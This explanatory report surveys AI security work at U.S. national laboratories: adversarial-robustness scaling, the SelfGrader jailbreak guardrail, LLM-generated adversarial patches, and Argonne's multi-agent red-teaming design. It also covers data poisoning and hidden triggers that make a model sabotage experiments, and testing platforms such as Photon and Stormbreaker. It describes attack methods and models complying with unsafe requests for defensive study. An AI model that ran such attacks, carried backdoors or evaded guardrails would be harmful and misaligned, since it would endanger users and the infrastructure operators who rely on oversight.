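The team concluded that the previous leading method had used too large a model and too little data. With the same amount of computing, they trained a model less than a third as large that reached 71.6 percent robustness, compared with 70.7 percent for the larger model. With more computing, they reached 73.7 percent, a new record.

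The record-setting Livermore model labeled 93.7 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, noticeably fewer than an ordinary classifier does. If attackers altered less than about 8 percent of the pictures, an ordinary classifier that got every unaltered picture right and every attacked picture wrong would make fewer mistakes than the Livermore model. Robustness is therefore worth the lost accuracy only where attacks are fairly common or a single successful one would do great harm.

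The team also concluded that robustness would level off near 90 percent however much computing anyone used. They estimated that people score about 90 percent too, and that matching them would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI processors of 2024. Their best model had taken a little over 10<sup>21</sup>. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, sorting small pictures into ten classes as robustly as people do would still occupy those processors for three years. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against relying on scale alone than for any exact ceiling.

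The 73.7 percent figure was the record in mid-2024 and may no longer be current. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defenses, tracks newer results. Researchers evidently still consider the underlying problem open, since a March 2026 paper citing the Livermore work is titled *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

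To find out why robustness might stop near 90 percent, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best model had labeled wrongly. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to label these pictures, and the three people then labeled the original versions. On average, the people's accuracy was 25 percent lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. GPT-4 labeled only 44 percent of the attacked pictures correctly.

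The team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked pictures that the model had labeled correctly. On that assumption, the average person would label 90.5 percent of the whole test set correctly, which is very close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

Some of the pictures no longer showed any recognizable object. Others clearly showed a different object from the one on the label, and both the model and most of the people named that object. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, "dog" is a sensible answer, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the file is still labelled "horse". These pictures may have appeared because an attack can fool a highly robust model only by changing a picture in ways that matter to people.

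The 10 percent figure is the estimated rate of human error on the attacked pictures, including mistakes on pictures that are hard but fair. The laboratory's own summary instead describes it as the share of attacked pictures whose labels no longer fit. The team used a separate rule to decide which pictures were valid: two of the four labelers had to get the picture right, or one had to get it right with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or about 7 percent of the test set.

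Removing those pictures raises the model's score to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent, so the model remains about 17 points behind people, as before. Bad labels are therefore a reason not to expect 100 percent on this benchmark, but they do not explain why machines do worse than people.

The human sample was very small, with only three people, all from the team. The comparison also favors people because the attacks targeted the model, and pictures designed to fool people might push human accuracy well below 90 percent. The team put some of the pictures in a public quiz to collect more answers, and suggested that future attacks should have to leave the object recognizable.

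In Livermore's account of the work, Bartoldson compares these attacks to coaxing a model into revealing information that could help create a weapon. The comparison is reasonable as motivation, but the experiment did not test it. Small changes to a prompt are harder to measure than small changes to an image, because two sentences can have the same meaning without sharing a word. No one can yet specify every permitted change to a prompt and train a model against the worst of them, so experiments on language models mostly use collections of known attacks.

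### Grading each prompt twice

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail of the same name against jailbreaks. A guardrail screens each prompt before a language model answers it. Many guardrails have a model write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and then search the text for that word. The wording can vary between runs, and no list of search words is complete. SelfGrader prompts the model for a number instead. It uses only the probabilities the model gives to each possible number, not the number the model would write.

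It works as follows:

1. SelfGrader puts the user's prompt inside a request to grade its maliciousness from 0 to 100. The request includes examples with grades, which cover harms such as violence, deception and violations of privacy.
2. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. SelfGrader keeps only the logits for the 101 numbers and converts them into probabilities.
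3. It discards all but the 20 or so most probable numbers and averages those, giving more weight to the more probable ones. This average is the maliciousness grade, *s*⁺.
4. It repeats the process with a request to grade how benign the prompt is, which produces a second grade, *s*⁻.
5. It combines the two grades and blocks the prompt if the result is above 50:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - s^{-})$$

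Suppose someone asks how to dispose of old fireworks. The model might grade the prompt 55 for maliciousness, because it concerns explosives, and 90 for benignness, because its purpose is safety. SelfGrader would block the question based on the first grade alone, but the combined score is 32.5, so it lets the question through. It would block a prompt with grades of 80 and 30, which would score 75.

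Averaging the possible grades by their probabilities makes the result steadier. If the model assigns a 50 percent probability each to 40 and 70, it may write either number, but the average is always 55. The U.S. Department of Energy's one-page project summary, *SelfGrader*, describes a scale of 0 to 9, whereas the main experiments used 0 to 100. With only two numbers to choose from, SelfGrader let through 11.1 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 2.5 percent for 101 numbers. Using 1,000 numbers made little further difference.

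The table gives average results for six families of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. A jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past the guardrail and the model then complies.

| Guardrail | Jailbreak prompts let through | Successful jailbreaks | Added time per prompt | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 9.98% | None | None |
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 9.20% | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB |
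| WildGuard | 39.02% | 6.25% | 4.77 s | 22.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner | 24.13% | 4.48% | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB |
| Token Highlighter | 7.55% | 3.34% | 27.78 s | 29.3 GB |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 0.11% | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB |

The second column is the better test of a guardrail, because the model refused about 90 percent of the jailbreak prompts without one. SelfGrader did worst on harmful requests in multiple languages, letting through nearly 12 percent of them. Another guardrail, QGuard, stopped every attack, but only because it blocked almost every harmless prompt too.

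SelfGrader needs little extra memory because the model that answers the prompt also does the grading. The check took 0.77 seconds, nearly doubling the 0.86 seconds the model took to respond without a guardrail.

SelfGrader blocked 1.9 percent of harmless prompts, including mathematics and programming problems and questions that merely sound dangerous. That is good by the field's standards, but it could still be a nuisance in practice. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak attempt, SelfGrader would block about 20 harmless prompts for every real attack it stopped.

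Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the benign grade, SelfGrader let through even fewer jailbreaks, 1.2 percent, but it blocked 29 percent of harmless prompts. It let through 48 percent of jailbreaks without the maliciousness grade and 70 percent without the graded examples. The benign grade therefore mainly reduces false alarms, while detection depends heavily on the examples.

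An attacker who knows about a guardrail can search for wording that gets past it. The researchers tried an automated search of this kind, and none of its prompts got through. This is better evidence than a test on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, though a different search might find a prompt that does get through.

The SelfGrader paper also proves that, with enough graded examples, SelfGrader's score will probably be within a certain margin of the correct one. But that margin includes the model's error multiplied by 100, so an error of 0.1 would allow the score to be off by 10 points. The proof covers only prompts like those in the evaluation, so it gives little assurance about jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet.

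The right grade for a prompt also depends on who sent it, and SelfGrader has no information about the sender. Livermore could change the instructions and examples to suit its explosives chemists, but the looser standard would then apply to everyone who used the model.

Three of SelfGrader's four authors work at the University of Nevada, Reno, and the fourth, Olivera Kotevska, works at Oak Ridge. The Office of Science's computing research program helped fund the work, which the U.S. Department of Energy lists under that program's AI for Science effort. Neither the affiliations nor the funding statement mentions CAISER. The paper is good evidence that Oak Ridge staff study jailbreaks, but it should not count as one of the center's products.

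### Using one model to attack another

Another Oak Ridge experiment tested an attack instead of a defense. The researchers used open language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-Instruct, to write short pieces of text called adversarial patches. The patches could change whether DistilBERT, a small language model, classified a film review as positive or negative.

The attackers needed only DistilBERT's confidence scores, not access to its internals. The scores showed whether each new patch was bringing them closer to a different classification, so an operator could make this attack harder by keeping the scores private. SelfGrader uses similar information for defence and never has to show its scores to the user.

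This work showed that the method is feasible on a small, old model. The public database lists Oak Ridge as the research organization and the Department of Energy as the only sponsor, so the entry does not show whether CAISER took part. But CAISER researchers have built tools for attacking models, including the workbench presented in *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) and the large-scale search system described in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*.

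### Argonne's design for scientific assistants

The attacks used to test SelfGrader were mostly general, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, argue that such tests miss many of the dangers in a laboratory. A general filter would probably catch a crude request for a weapon, but it takes knowledge of biology to recognize that a technical question about improving a virus could be dangerous. All three work at Argonne, and the Office of Science funded their work.

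Threats to a model can arise while it is in use or during its training. An attacker might get a model in use to reveal unpublished results from a drug trial, or send it a malformed file that ties up a shared supercomputer. During training, an attacker might falsify data on an alloy's properties, or plant a hidden trigger that makes the model sabotage an experiment when a particular chemical appears.

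Poisoning is especially worrying because a very small amount may be enough to compromise a model. The Argonne paper cites medical research in which poisoning 0.001 percent of a dataset with false information could make a language model produce harmful content while still passing standard medical exams. Los Alamos researchers have developed a possible remedy that purifies data before a model trains on it. They presented it at a 2025 conference, and the laboratory's LDRD program funded the work, according to Los Alamos.

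The Argonne researchers propose using several AI agents to generate new tests automatically. A coordinating agent chooses the field and the type of attack. One agent with expertise in the field suggests plausible dangers, and another turns them into prompts. A third scores each prompt for clarity, effectiveness and subtlety, and sends it back for revision if any score is below a threshold, so a prompt that is effective but obvious would not pass. The last agent removes near-duplicates and tries the remaining prompts on several models and safety filters. Prompts that fail this final check may go to a human reviewer.

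Separating the jobs makes sense because a single model that both invents an attack and judges it has conflicting objectives. But the method keeps the prompts that succeed against a particular group of models, so those models will look worse on the finished test than others that are equally vulnerable.

The defense has three layers. The first continually attacks the system to look for weaknesses, the second is a safety-trained language model that does the main reasoning, and the third filters inputs and outputs. SelfGrader could serve as an input filter.

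The paper describes a plan to use the successful attacks both to train the safer model and to evaluate it. It criticizes developers for tuning models to pass well-known tests without making them safer, but its own design could easily produce the same result. The obvious solution is to reserve some attacks for evaluation only, preferably from fields that the training did not cover.

So far this is a design with very little experimental evidence behind it. The paper gives examples in which GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to unsafe requests about chemistry, biology and infrastructure. It does not report how many prompts the team tried or how often the models refused, so the examples show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. GPT-3.5 was also several years out of date when the paper appeared. The team was still building a prototype when Chaturvedi presented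 the work in June 2026, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*. The team has promised to measure how well the defenses work and how much computing they need.

### Easier ways to attack a real system

All of these attacks work by giving a model carefully chosen data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a review from Sandia, covers weaknesses in models, data, software, hardware and the environment in which a model runs. It argues that if an attacker has access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks.

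At the utility, for instance, an intruder might replace the file that contains the alarm sorter's weights, or change the ranking after the sorter has finished. Adversarial training would not help against either. Research on deceptive inputs is still useful, because anyone can type a prompt into a public chatbot or put tape on a stop sign without breaking into anything. But a robustness score covers only part of an operator's risk, and perhaps a small part if the model runs on a poorly protected network.

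The choice of models and data also limits the results. The SelfGrader experiments used language models with between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters that anyone can download. Such models are convenient for research because SelfGrader needs to read logits, which a company may not reveal for its commercial model. A larger model might grade prompts more accurately, but it might also understand disguised requests that a smaller one would fail to follow. The Livermore results show that the effect of scale is hard to guess, since even for image classifiers it took a large set of training runs to work out how robustness changes with scale.

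CIFAR-10 and the standard collections of jailbreaks are public, so other researchers can check the results, but developers can also tune their defenses to the same data, deliberately or not. A nuclear inspector's satellite images or a utility's control data would provide a more realistic test, but the laboratories often could not publish such data, and a detailed account of a successful attack might help future attackers.

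The published experiments also mostly count wrong labels and forbidden answers, but an operator needs to know what damage those errors would cause. A misranked alarm might waste a few minutes, or it might black out a city. Sandia's STAISYS project is meant to estimate that kind of damage.

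## Platforms built to test AI models

Most of the experiments described so far tested one attack or one defense on a few models chosen by the researchers. Oak Ridge and Livermore have also built platforms that let people run many tests on a model of their choice. At the national laboratories, the word "testbed" often means a computer for trying out new hardware and software, and seven of the laboratories have such machines dedicated to AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. Staff also use these machines for red teaming, partly because the machines can hold sensitive data. The four platforms below consist mainly of software, though Photon needs a very large computer.

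| Platform | Built by | Made public | What goes in | What the tester can vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Oak Ridge | February 2025 | A model and one picture | The attack, its strength, and the part of the picture it may alter |
| Photon | Oak Ridge | March 2026 | A model and a catalog of published attacks | The attacks and their settings, which the program adjusts by itself |
| Mjölnir | Livermore and CESER | April 2026 | A model for energy operations, planning or grid management | The attack |
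| Stormbreaker | Livermore and CESER | July 2026 | A language model or AI agent, and a task in a power system | The model, instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings |

### Photon and the program behind it

CAISER's researchers made Photon by adapting DeepHyper, a program for tuning neural networks. Anyone who trains a network must first choose its hyperparameters, such as the number of artificial neurons in each layer. The only sure way to test a combination is to train a network with it, which can take hours, so nobody can try them all.

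DeepHyper uses Bayesian optimization to decide which combinations to try. It fits a cheap statistical model to the results so far, and that model predicts how well an untried combination *x* will do, *μ*(*x*), and how uncertain the prediction is, *σ*(*x*). DeepHyper then tries the combination with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The number *κ* sets how much the search favors uncertain combinations. Suppose combination A has a predicted result of 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and B has a predicted result of 60 with an uncertainty of 10. If *κ* is 0.5, A scores higher, 71 to 65, and the search stays close to what already works. If *κ* is 2, B scores higher, 80 to 74, and the search moves to less familiar combinations.

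On a supercomputer, thousands of processors can try combinations at the same time. In the usual arrangement one central manager does all the choosing, and the processors wait in line for its instructions. Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization*, removed the manager. Each processor, or "worker", runs its own search in a loop:

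1. It picks the combination with the highest score and tries it.
2. It writes the result to storage that all the workers share.
3. It reads whatever results the others have added, without waiting for those still at work.
4. It updates its own statistical model and starts again.

Each worker draws its own *κ* at random, so some refine the best combination found so far while others explore different ones. A worker's *κ* also shrinks from one trial to the next and then resets to its starting value, which keeps the worker from getting stuck permanently in either refining or exploring.

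Photon applies this kind of search to attacks. It first tries attacks from the scientific literature on the target model, then refines the ones that work while continuing to look for new weaknesses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes "attack agents" that share findings as they go, so that when one agent's attack succeeds, the others can build on it. The search ends when the model's performance stops getting worse.

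A search can stop finding improvements even when the model has more weaknesses, because it may only have exhausted the variations on the attacks it started with. Agents that all copy the best shared attack may also find many versions of the same weakness. The random spread of *κ* in DeepHyper is a sensible protection against that, and Photon presumably has something similar, but Oak Ridge has not published the details. It also has not explained how Photon scores an attack. Scoring matters a great deal when the target is a language model, because a program has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and bad judgments will misdirect the whole search.

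### What 60,000 prompts an hour means

Oak Ridge says Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Frontier and keeps 1,920 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) more than 95 percent busy.

The laboratory does not state whether both figures describe the same run. If they do, each processor handled about 31 prompts an hour, or one every 115 seconds. That is slow for a language model; an 8-billion-parameter model in the SelfGrader experiments responded in less than a second. Photon's target may have been much larger. If each copy ran on eight processors, for example, 240 copies would each have handled 250 prompts an hour, or one every 14 seconds. Writing the attacks and judging the answers may also have taken some of the time. If the 60,000 prompts came from a smaller run, the rate per processor would be higher.

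The laboratory compares Photon with human red teams, who could take years to do the same amount of work. At five minutes a prompt, one person would need about two and a half working years to get through 60,000 prompts, though a team of ten could finish in three months. A comparison with other automated tools would be more useful.

The utilization figure given for Photon matches an earlier one for DeepHyper. Egelé and colleagues reported "above 95%" utilization on 1,920 processors of Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne, when tuning networks that predict how pairs of drugs affect the growth of cancer cells. On Polaris, 1,920 was the largest number of processors an ordinary job could use. Frontier has 37,632, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Turning AI into something we can trust*, so 1,920 is only about 5 percent of the machine. Oak Ridge staff may have repeated the older test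 at the same size, or the laboratory may have used DeepHyper's figures to describe Photon. Jack Hutchins, an engineer at the laboratory, describes the 95 percent as achieved on Frontier, which favors the first explanation, but Oak Ridge has not published the measurement.

Egelé and colleagues define utilization as

$$U = \frac{\text{total time the workers spent on trials}}{\text{number of workers} \times \text{length of the job}}$$

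They also explain that utilization can mislead, because a search can keep its processors busy simply by choosing trials that take a long time. They therefore counted completed trials as well. With 1,920 workers, the search without a manager completed 29,222 trials, while the one with a manager completed 6,055, at a utilization below 25 percent. *rush* (2026), a paper on distributed computing in the programming language R, counts the time spent choosing the next trial as well as running it, which makes the same search look busier.

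High utilization is an engineering achievement, because an idle supercomputer is very expensive, but neither utilization nor the number of prompts measures the safety of any model. Photon's throughput might be the same whether a model refused all 60,000 prompts sent in an hour or complied with half of them. To learn something about a model, a reader needs to know which model was tested, how many of the attacks worked, what they got the model to do, and how many separate weaknesses they revealed, none of which is in Oak Ridge's account of Photon.

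Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) published a test of this kind in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a report from the technology company Cisco. They measured how well eight language models that anyone can download resisted automated attacks, both in a single message and over a longer conversation, and found serious weaknesses in all eight. Developers can act on these results, and other researchers can try to reproduce them.

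Sending a model many prompts helps testers find rare failures. If a tester sent a model 60,000 independent prompts of a certain kind and none succeeded, the tester could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 20,000 such prompts would work. This calculation does not apply directly to Photon, whose prompts are not independent because each depends on what worked before. It also does not cover other kinds of prompt, which an attacker could use.

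The best evidence for Photon would be a test of how many more weaknesses it finds than a program that tries the same catalog of attacks in random order. Egelé and colleagues made a similar comparison for DeepHyper. On 1,920 workers, their method found a network with an error of 0.079, against 0.096 for trying combinations at random and 0.100 for the search with a central manager. They ran each experiment only once, so they called their results on quality inconclusive.

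Repeated runs would matter for Photon too. When workers share results without waiting for each other, small timing differences change what each one tries next, so, as *rush* points out, two searches with the same starting settings may produce different results. If a developer tries to fix a weakness and then gets fewer successful jailbreaks from a second Photon run, the fix may have worked, or the second search may have found fewer by chance.

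Some of the missing results may exist but be unavailable to the public. Begoli, Sadovnik, Hutchins and Prasanna Balaprakash, one of DeepHyper's developers, worked on an LDRD project about finding vulnerabilities in AI models at scale. The project ended in fiscal year 2025, and its subject and staff suggest that it produced or contributed to Photon. The laboratory has restricted its results as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is not secret but that the government does not release freely. It would make sense to restrict a list of working jailbreaks, but a success rate for an old public model would be much less dangerous to release.

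It is also unclear who may use Photon. Before its release, Begoli talked about evaluating large numbers of models, including those in tools that protect infrastructure automatically. He said a manual assessment takes "months and months," while an agency may need to deploy a system within a month. CAISER was working with Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to spread its tools across the government, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Federal agencies are therefore the most likely users, but Oak Ridge has not named one that has tested a model with Photon.

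### Lantern and the single attack

Photon automates the search for attacks, whereas Lantern puts a person in charge of it. Young and colleagues built Lantern because they thought academic experiments portrayed attackers unrealistically. Researchers usually run an attack on thousands of images and report the percentage that fooled the model, but a real attacker may care about only one image.

Someone who wants to stop a face recognition system from matching his photograph with an older one in a database needs an attack to work only on his own face, and he can keep adjusting it until it does. A security officer can therefore learn rather little about his chances from the attack's average success rate, even if that rate is only 2 percent and would look weak in a journal.

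A Lantern user selects a model, uploads a picture, and chooses a type of attack. The user can change the attack's settings and draw on the picture to mark the area the attack may alter. Lantern then shows the original, the altered version, the difference between them, and the model's answers. If the change is too obvious or the attack fails, the user adjusts the settings and tries again.

The attacks come mostly from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, partly funded by DARPA, with more than 30 built-in methods of deceiving a finished model. Lantern adds an interface that reads the code for each attack, identifies its settings, and creates the on-screen controls automatically. A researcher can therefore add a new attack with a few lines of code, and someone who can't program can then use it. Adding a model still takes some programming, so a nonexpert needs a specialist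 to prepare the system first.

Young and colleagues give two demonstrations. In one, the user tries to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by altering only the area around the bumper. They call the attack a success because the model labels the altered picture a minivan, which is the correct label. They probably meant "sports car", an unfortunate slip in a paper with so few results. In the other demonstration, on face recognition, a strong attack with the standard settings left visible noise on the picture. Changing the settings made the attack more effective and harder to notice.

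These demonstrations show that the tool works as an interface, but not how often nonexperts succeed with it or whether they find attacks that an automated search would miss. A trial with a dozen users would have answered both questions. The team left more quantitative results to future work, which would connect Lantern to a program for measuring attacks and defenses.

Lantern is probably most useful for persuading people. An official who has read that face recognition is 99 percent accurate may learn more from defeating it once on a screen than from a table of averages. One success proves that an attack is possible, which is sometimes enough to make a decision, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another, because the user may have tried harder on one of them.

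Begoli's staff have used Lantern in their own evaluations, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Young and colleagues intend it for machine learning scientists and AI security researchers, and for demonstrations to nonexperts. Oak Ridge's LDRD program paid for Lantern.

### Mjölnir and the models utilities use

Livermore built Mjölnir for comparing models. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), a utility or vendor uploads a model, runs a set of attacks on it, and gets measurements of how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something around it has failed or an intruder has compromised it.

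A model that forecasts electricity demand may have been trained on the consumption records of individual factories, and an attacker might recover some of those records with well-chosen queries. A utility that tested only for accuracy would miss this exposure, because the leak could happen without affecting the forecasts or the power supply.

Mjölnir's main attraction is that it puts every model through the same tests. Our utility, for example, might be choosing between alarm sorters from two vendors that both claim to have tested their products thoroughly. The vendors will have used different attacks and different definitions of success, so their claims are not comparable. On Mjölnir, the utility could run identical attacks on both sorters and see which is more robust, and by how much.

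One sorter might resist false readings better while the other leaks less data, and the utility would have to decide which weakness matters more. The ranking also depends on which attacks Livermore has included, and the department has not published a list of them.

A vendor may hesitate to upload a valuable model, even to a national laboratory. A utility that rents a model through a company's website has no file to upload and would need the company's help. The department offers the platform to utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories, research institutions and other "qualified organizations", but does not explain in its announcement what qualifies an organization, what testing costs, or who sees the results.

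The announcement gives no results, even for an anonymous model. A utility could reasonably keep its own scores private, since they might show an intruder which attack to use. But Livermore could publish scores for a few public models, or for models it built for the purpose. Those scores would at least show whether the platform can tell a robust model from a fragile one.

### Stormbreaker and tests that change

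Mjölnir suits models that take in data and produce a forecast or a ranking. Language models are harder to test because their behavior depends so much on how people set them up. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, are harder still. Livermore and CESER extended Mjölnir to test both, and called the result Stormbreaker.

The usual way to compare language models is a static benchmark, a fixed set of problems that every model tries to solve. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that this is useful for comparing models, but argues that a system's performance depends on more than the model. It can also depend on the operator's instructions, the wording of a request, any written guidance for the task, the available tools and the system the agent is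 working on. In a dynamic test, the tester changes these too.

Stormbreaker has two main methods. In one of them, configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more parts of the setup, keeps the rest the same, and measures the effect.

In a hypothetical example, a utility wants an agent to read alarms and identify which circuit breaker has failed. In 20 simulated faults, it finds the right breaker 18 times. The testers rewrite its instructions and it succeeds 17 times, a difference that could easily be chance. They restore the old instructions but delay the substation readings by a minute, and the agent succeeds only nine times. The utility now has good reason to spend money on faster data rather than on rewording the instructions. The agent would have scored 90 percent on a static benchmark that always supplied fresh readings, and the testers would not have found the problem.

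Testing is difficult because there are so many possible setups. With six parts and three versions of each, there are 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 14,580 tests. Changing one part at a time cuts the number of setups to 13, but it misses versions that cause harm only in combination. For instance, an instruction to "trust the latest reading" might help when the data is fresh and do damage when it is late. Testers will need to choose combinations carefully, much as Sandia's STAISYS team plans to design its experiments statistically.

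Limit discovery means making a scenario harder until the model fails. In another invented example, the utility simulates an ice storm and tests whether the agent puts the most urgent alarm first. The utility does ten runs at each rate of alarms. The agent succeeds in all ten at 5, 10 and 20 alarms a minute, in eight at 40, and in three at 80. If the utility requires at least nine successes in ten, the agent's limit is between 20 and 40 alarms a minute. The utility might decide that human operators should take over at 20.

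This limit is more useful to an operator than a single pass mark because it shows when to stop relying on the system. But it applies only to the kind of difficulty that the testers increased. The same agent might fail at ten alarms a minute if half the sensors had frozen, and nobody would know unless they had tested for that.

The department also wants Stormbreaker to show how well AI could help someone attack a power system. The utility learns less when an agent fails at an attack than when one fails at defense. If a defensive agent fails, the utility knows not to depend on it in that setup, but a determined attacker could give a model that failed at an attack better tools or instructions and succeed. A test of offensive ability therefore shows the least that a model can do, and a failure is reassuring only if the testers first tried hard to get the model's best performance.

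Results from dynamic tests are easy to report selectively. A vendor that has tried 100 setups can advertise the one in which its agent did best. Static benchmarks avoid this because every model takes the same test, but developers can train their models to do well on a test that never changes. A utility would do best to shortlist candidates using a fixed set of problems, then test those candidates in conditions like its own.

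Published research from Germany supports the idea behind Stormbreaker. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built *CritBench*, which tests how well language model agents carry out cyber tasks in digital substations. They tested five models, some from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The models understood the technical standards that substations use but struggled to manipulate a system that kept changing as they worked. A written exam on the standards would have missed that weakness. Newer models may have overcome it, so the result is little reassurance to utilities.

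Utilities, grid operators, technology companies, national laboratories and other organizations can ask the AI-FORTS program to demonstrate Stormbreaker or collaborate with them. Neither Livermore nor CESER has published a result from the platform. The department presents it as a way to measure how reliable AI models are and how useful they would be to attackers. It does not mention misalignment, although tests of agents could also reveal behavior that nobody asked for.

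### Real equipment at the Rockies laboratory

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has a red-teaming environment that more closely resembles a physical grid. Its ARIES platform combines simulated power systems with real devices, and the ARIES Cyber Range lets researchers attack AI models in isolation from working systems, according to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*.

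The laboratory is using it in a project on inverters, the devices that convert power from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California leads the project and CESER sponsors it. The partners are developing AI that detects attacks on large groups of inverters and limits the damage. NLR and Cornell Tech, a campus of Cornell University, are working out a structured method for attacking that AI in cooperation with its developers, who can then correct the faults the attacks reveal.

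Mjölnir is a service for many outside models, while the work at NLR concentrates on the models from one project. The NLR work is therefore poorly suited to comparing products, but it is useful for studying the consequences of an attack. Because the test setup includes real devices, researchers can see how the voltage responds if someone tricks an inverter's protective AI into disconnecting healthy equipment. Mjölnir's users can also observe the effects of an attack, but the department has not explained how realistically the platform represents the grid.

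Like the Livermore platforms, the environment has not yet produced public results on any model. The partners planned to use the project's second phase to test and refine the AI and demonstrate it with equipment attached.

### Users and outside checks

Neither Oak Ridge nor Livermore has publicly named an outside organization that has tested a model on any of the four platforms. In the press, FedScoop based its report on Mjölnir on the department's announcement, and *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) repeated Oak Ridge's account. The performance claims for Photon, Mjölnir and Stormbreaker therefore come only from the people who built or paid for the platforms. Lantern at least has an article describing its design in some detail.

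DeepHyper, the program on which Photon is built, is much better documented. Its developers released it as open-source software and published their experiments, including the disappointing results, and the *rush* researchers have since used its measure of utilization in their own comparison. However, this evidence all concerns tuning neural networks. A method that is good at finding hyperparameters might well be good at finding jailbreaks, but the two problems are different enough that someone should test whether it is.

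Dioptra, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's platform for testing AI security, is a useful model of openness. Users can swap in different models and attacks, as they can with Lantern, and can also change the datasets and defenses. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) provides installation instructions, tutorials and examples alongside the public code. Outsiders who doubt a Dioptra result can rerun the test, whereas checking a result from Mjölnir would first require the department to grant them access.

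The laboratories may have good reasons to keep some of their attacks private, but they could still show that the platforms work. An independent group could plant known weaknesses in several models, mix those with sound ones, and give them to a laboratory without saying which were which. If Photon or Mjölnir found most of the planted weaknesses and raised few false alarms about the sound models, the laboratory could publish those results without releasing the attacks.

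## Proposed methods for judging whether a model can be trusted

A test result does not settle whether anyone should use a model. Mjölnir might show that one alarm sorter resists false readings better than another, but the utility would still have to decide whether the better one is good enough to run unattended. Researchers at Sandia have proposed ways to make such decisions, starting from a method the weapons laboratories already used for engineering simulations.

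### What engineers ask of a simulation

In 2007, three Sandia researchers published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, a table for judging how much a computer simulation's prediction should influence a decision. An engineer might use it, for example, when a simulation predicts whether a steel bracket will survive a fall. The table divides the evidence into six elements, which *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes as a quick way to find a simulation's strengths and weaknesses.

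Engineers grade each element from level 0 to level 3. The level they need depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much the decision relies on the simulation (Acquesta, 2024, *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Sandia slides).

At level 0 of the element called uncertainty quantification, the engineer assumes a single strength for the steel and relies on judgment. At level 1, the engineer allows for uncertainty but does not separate natural variation between brackets, which nobody can remove, from gaps in knowledge, which more testing could close. Level 2 requires separating the two and estimating the computer's numerical errors. Level 3 is for decisions that rest on the simulation itself, such as certifying a part. It allows no significant assumptions and requires review by independent experts.

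### The credibility technical basis

Acquesta's "credibility technical basis" adapts this table to AI. Credibility is the technical evidence behind a model. "Trustworthy" describes the model, for instance one whose developers know its biases and have accounted for them. Trust is the state of the person who uses the model's output to make a decision. Credibility can lead to a trustworthy model and then to trust, but people may also trust a model that has no credibility.

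| Element for a simulation | In the bracket example | Acquesta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Is the bracket the right shape? | Data representation |
| Physics models | Are these the right equations for bending steel? | Awareness of the subject, which may not be physics |
| Code verification | Does the software solve the equations correctly? | Code and solution evaluation |
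| Solution verification | How large is the numerical error in this run? | Code and solution evaluation |
| Validation | Do real brackets behave as predicted? | Validation |
| Uncertainty quantification | How much could the prediction vary? | Uncertainty quantification |
| None | None | Explainability |

Validation and uncertainty quantification are the easiest to apply to machine learning, presumably because an engineer can compare a model's predictions with reality no matter how it produces them. Verification is much harder to apply because it means checking that a computer solves the equations correctly, and a machine learning model does not start with equations.

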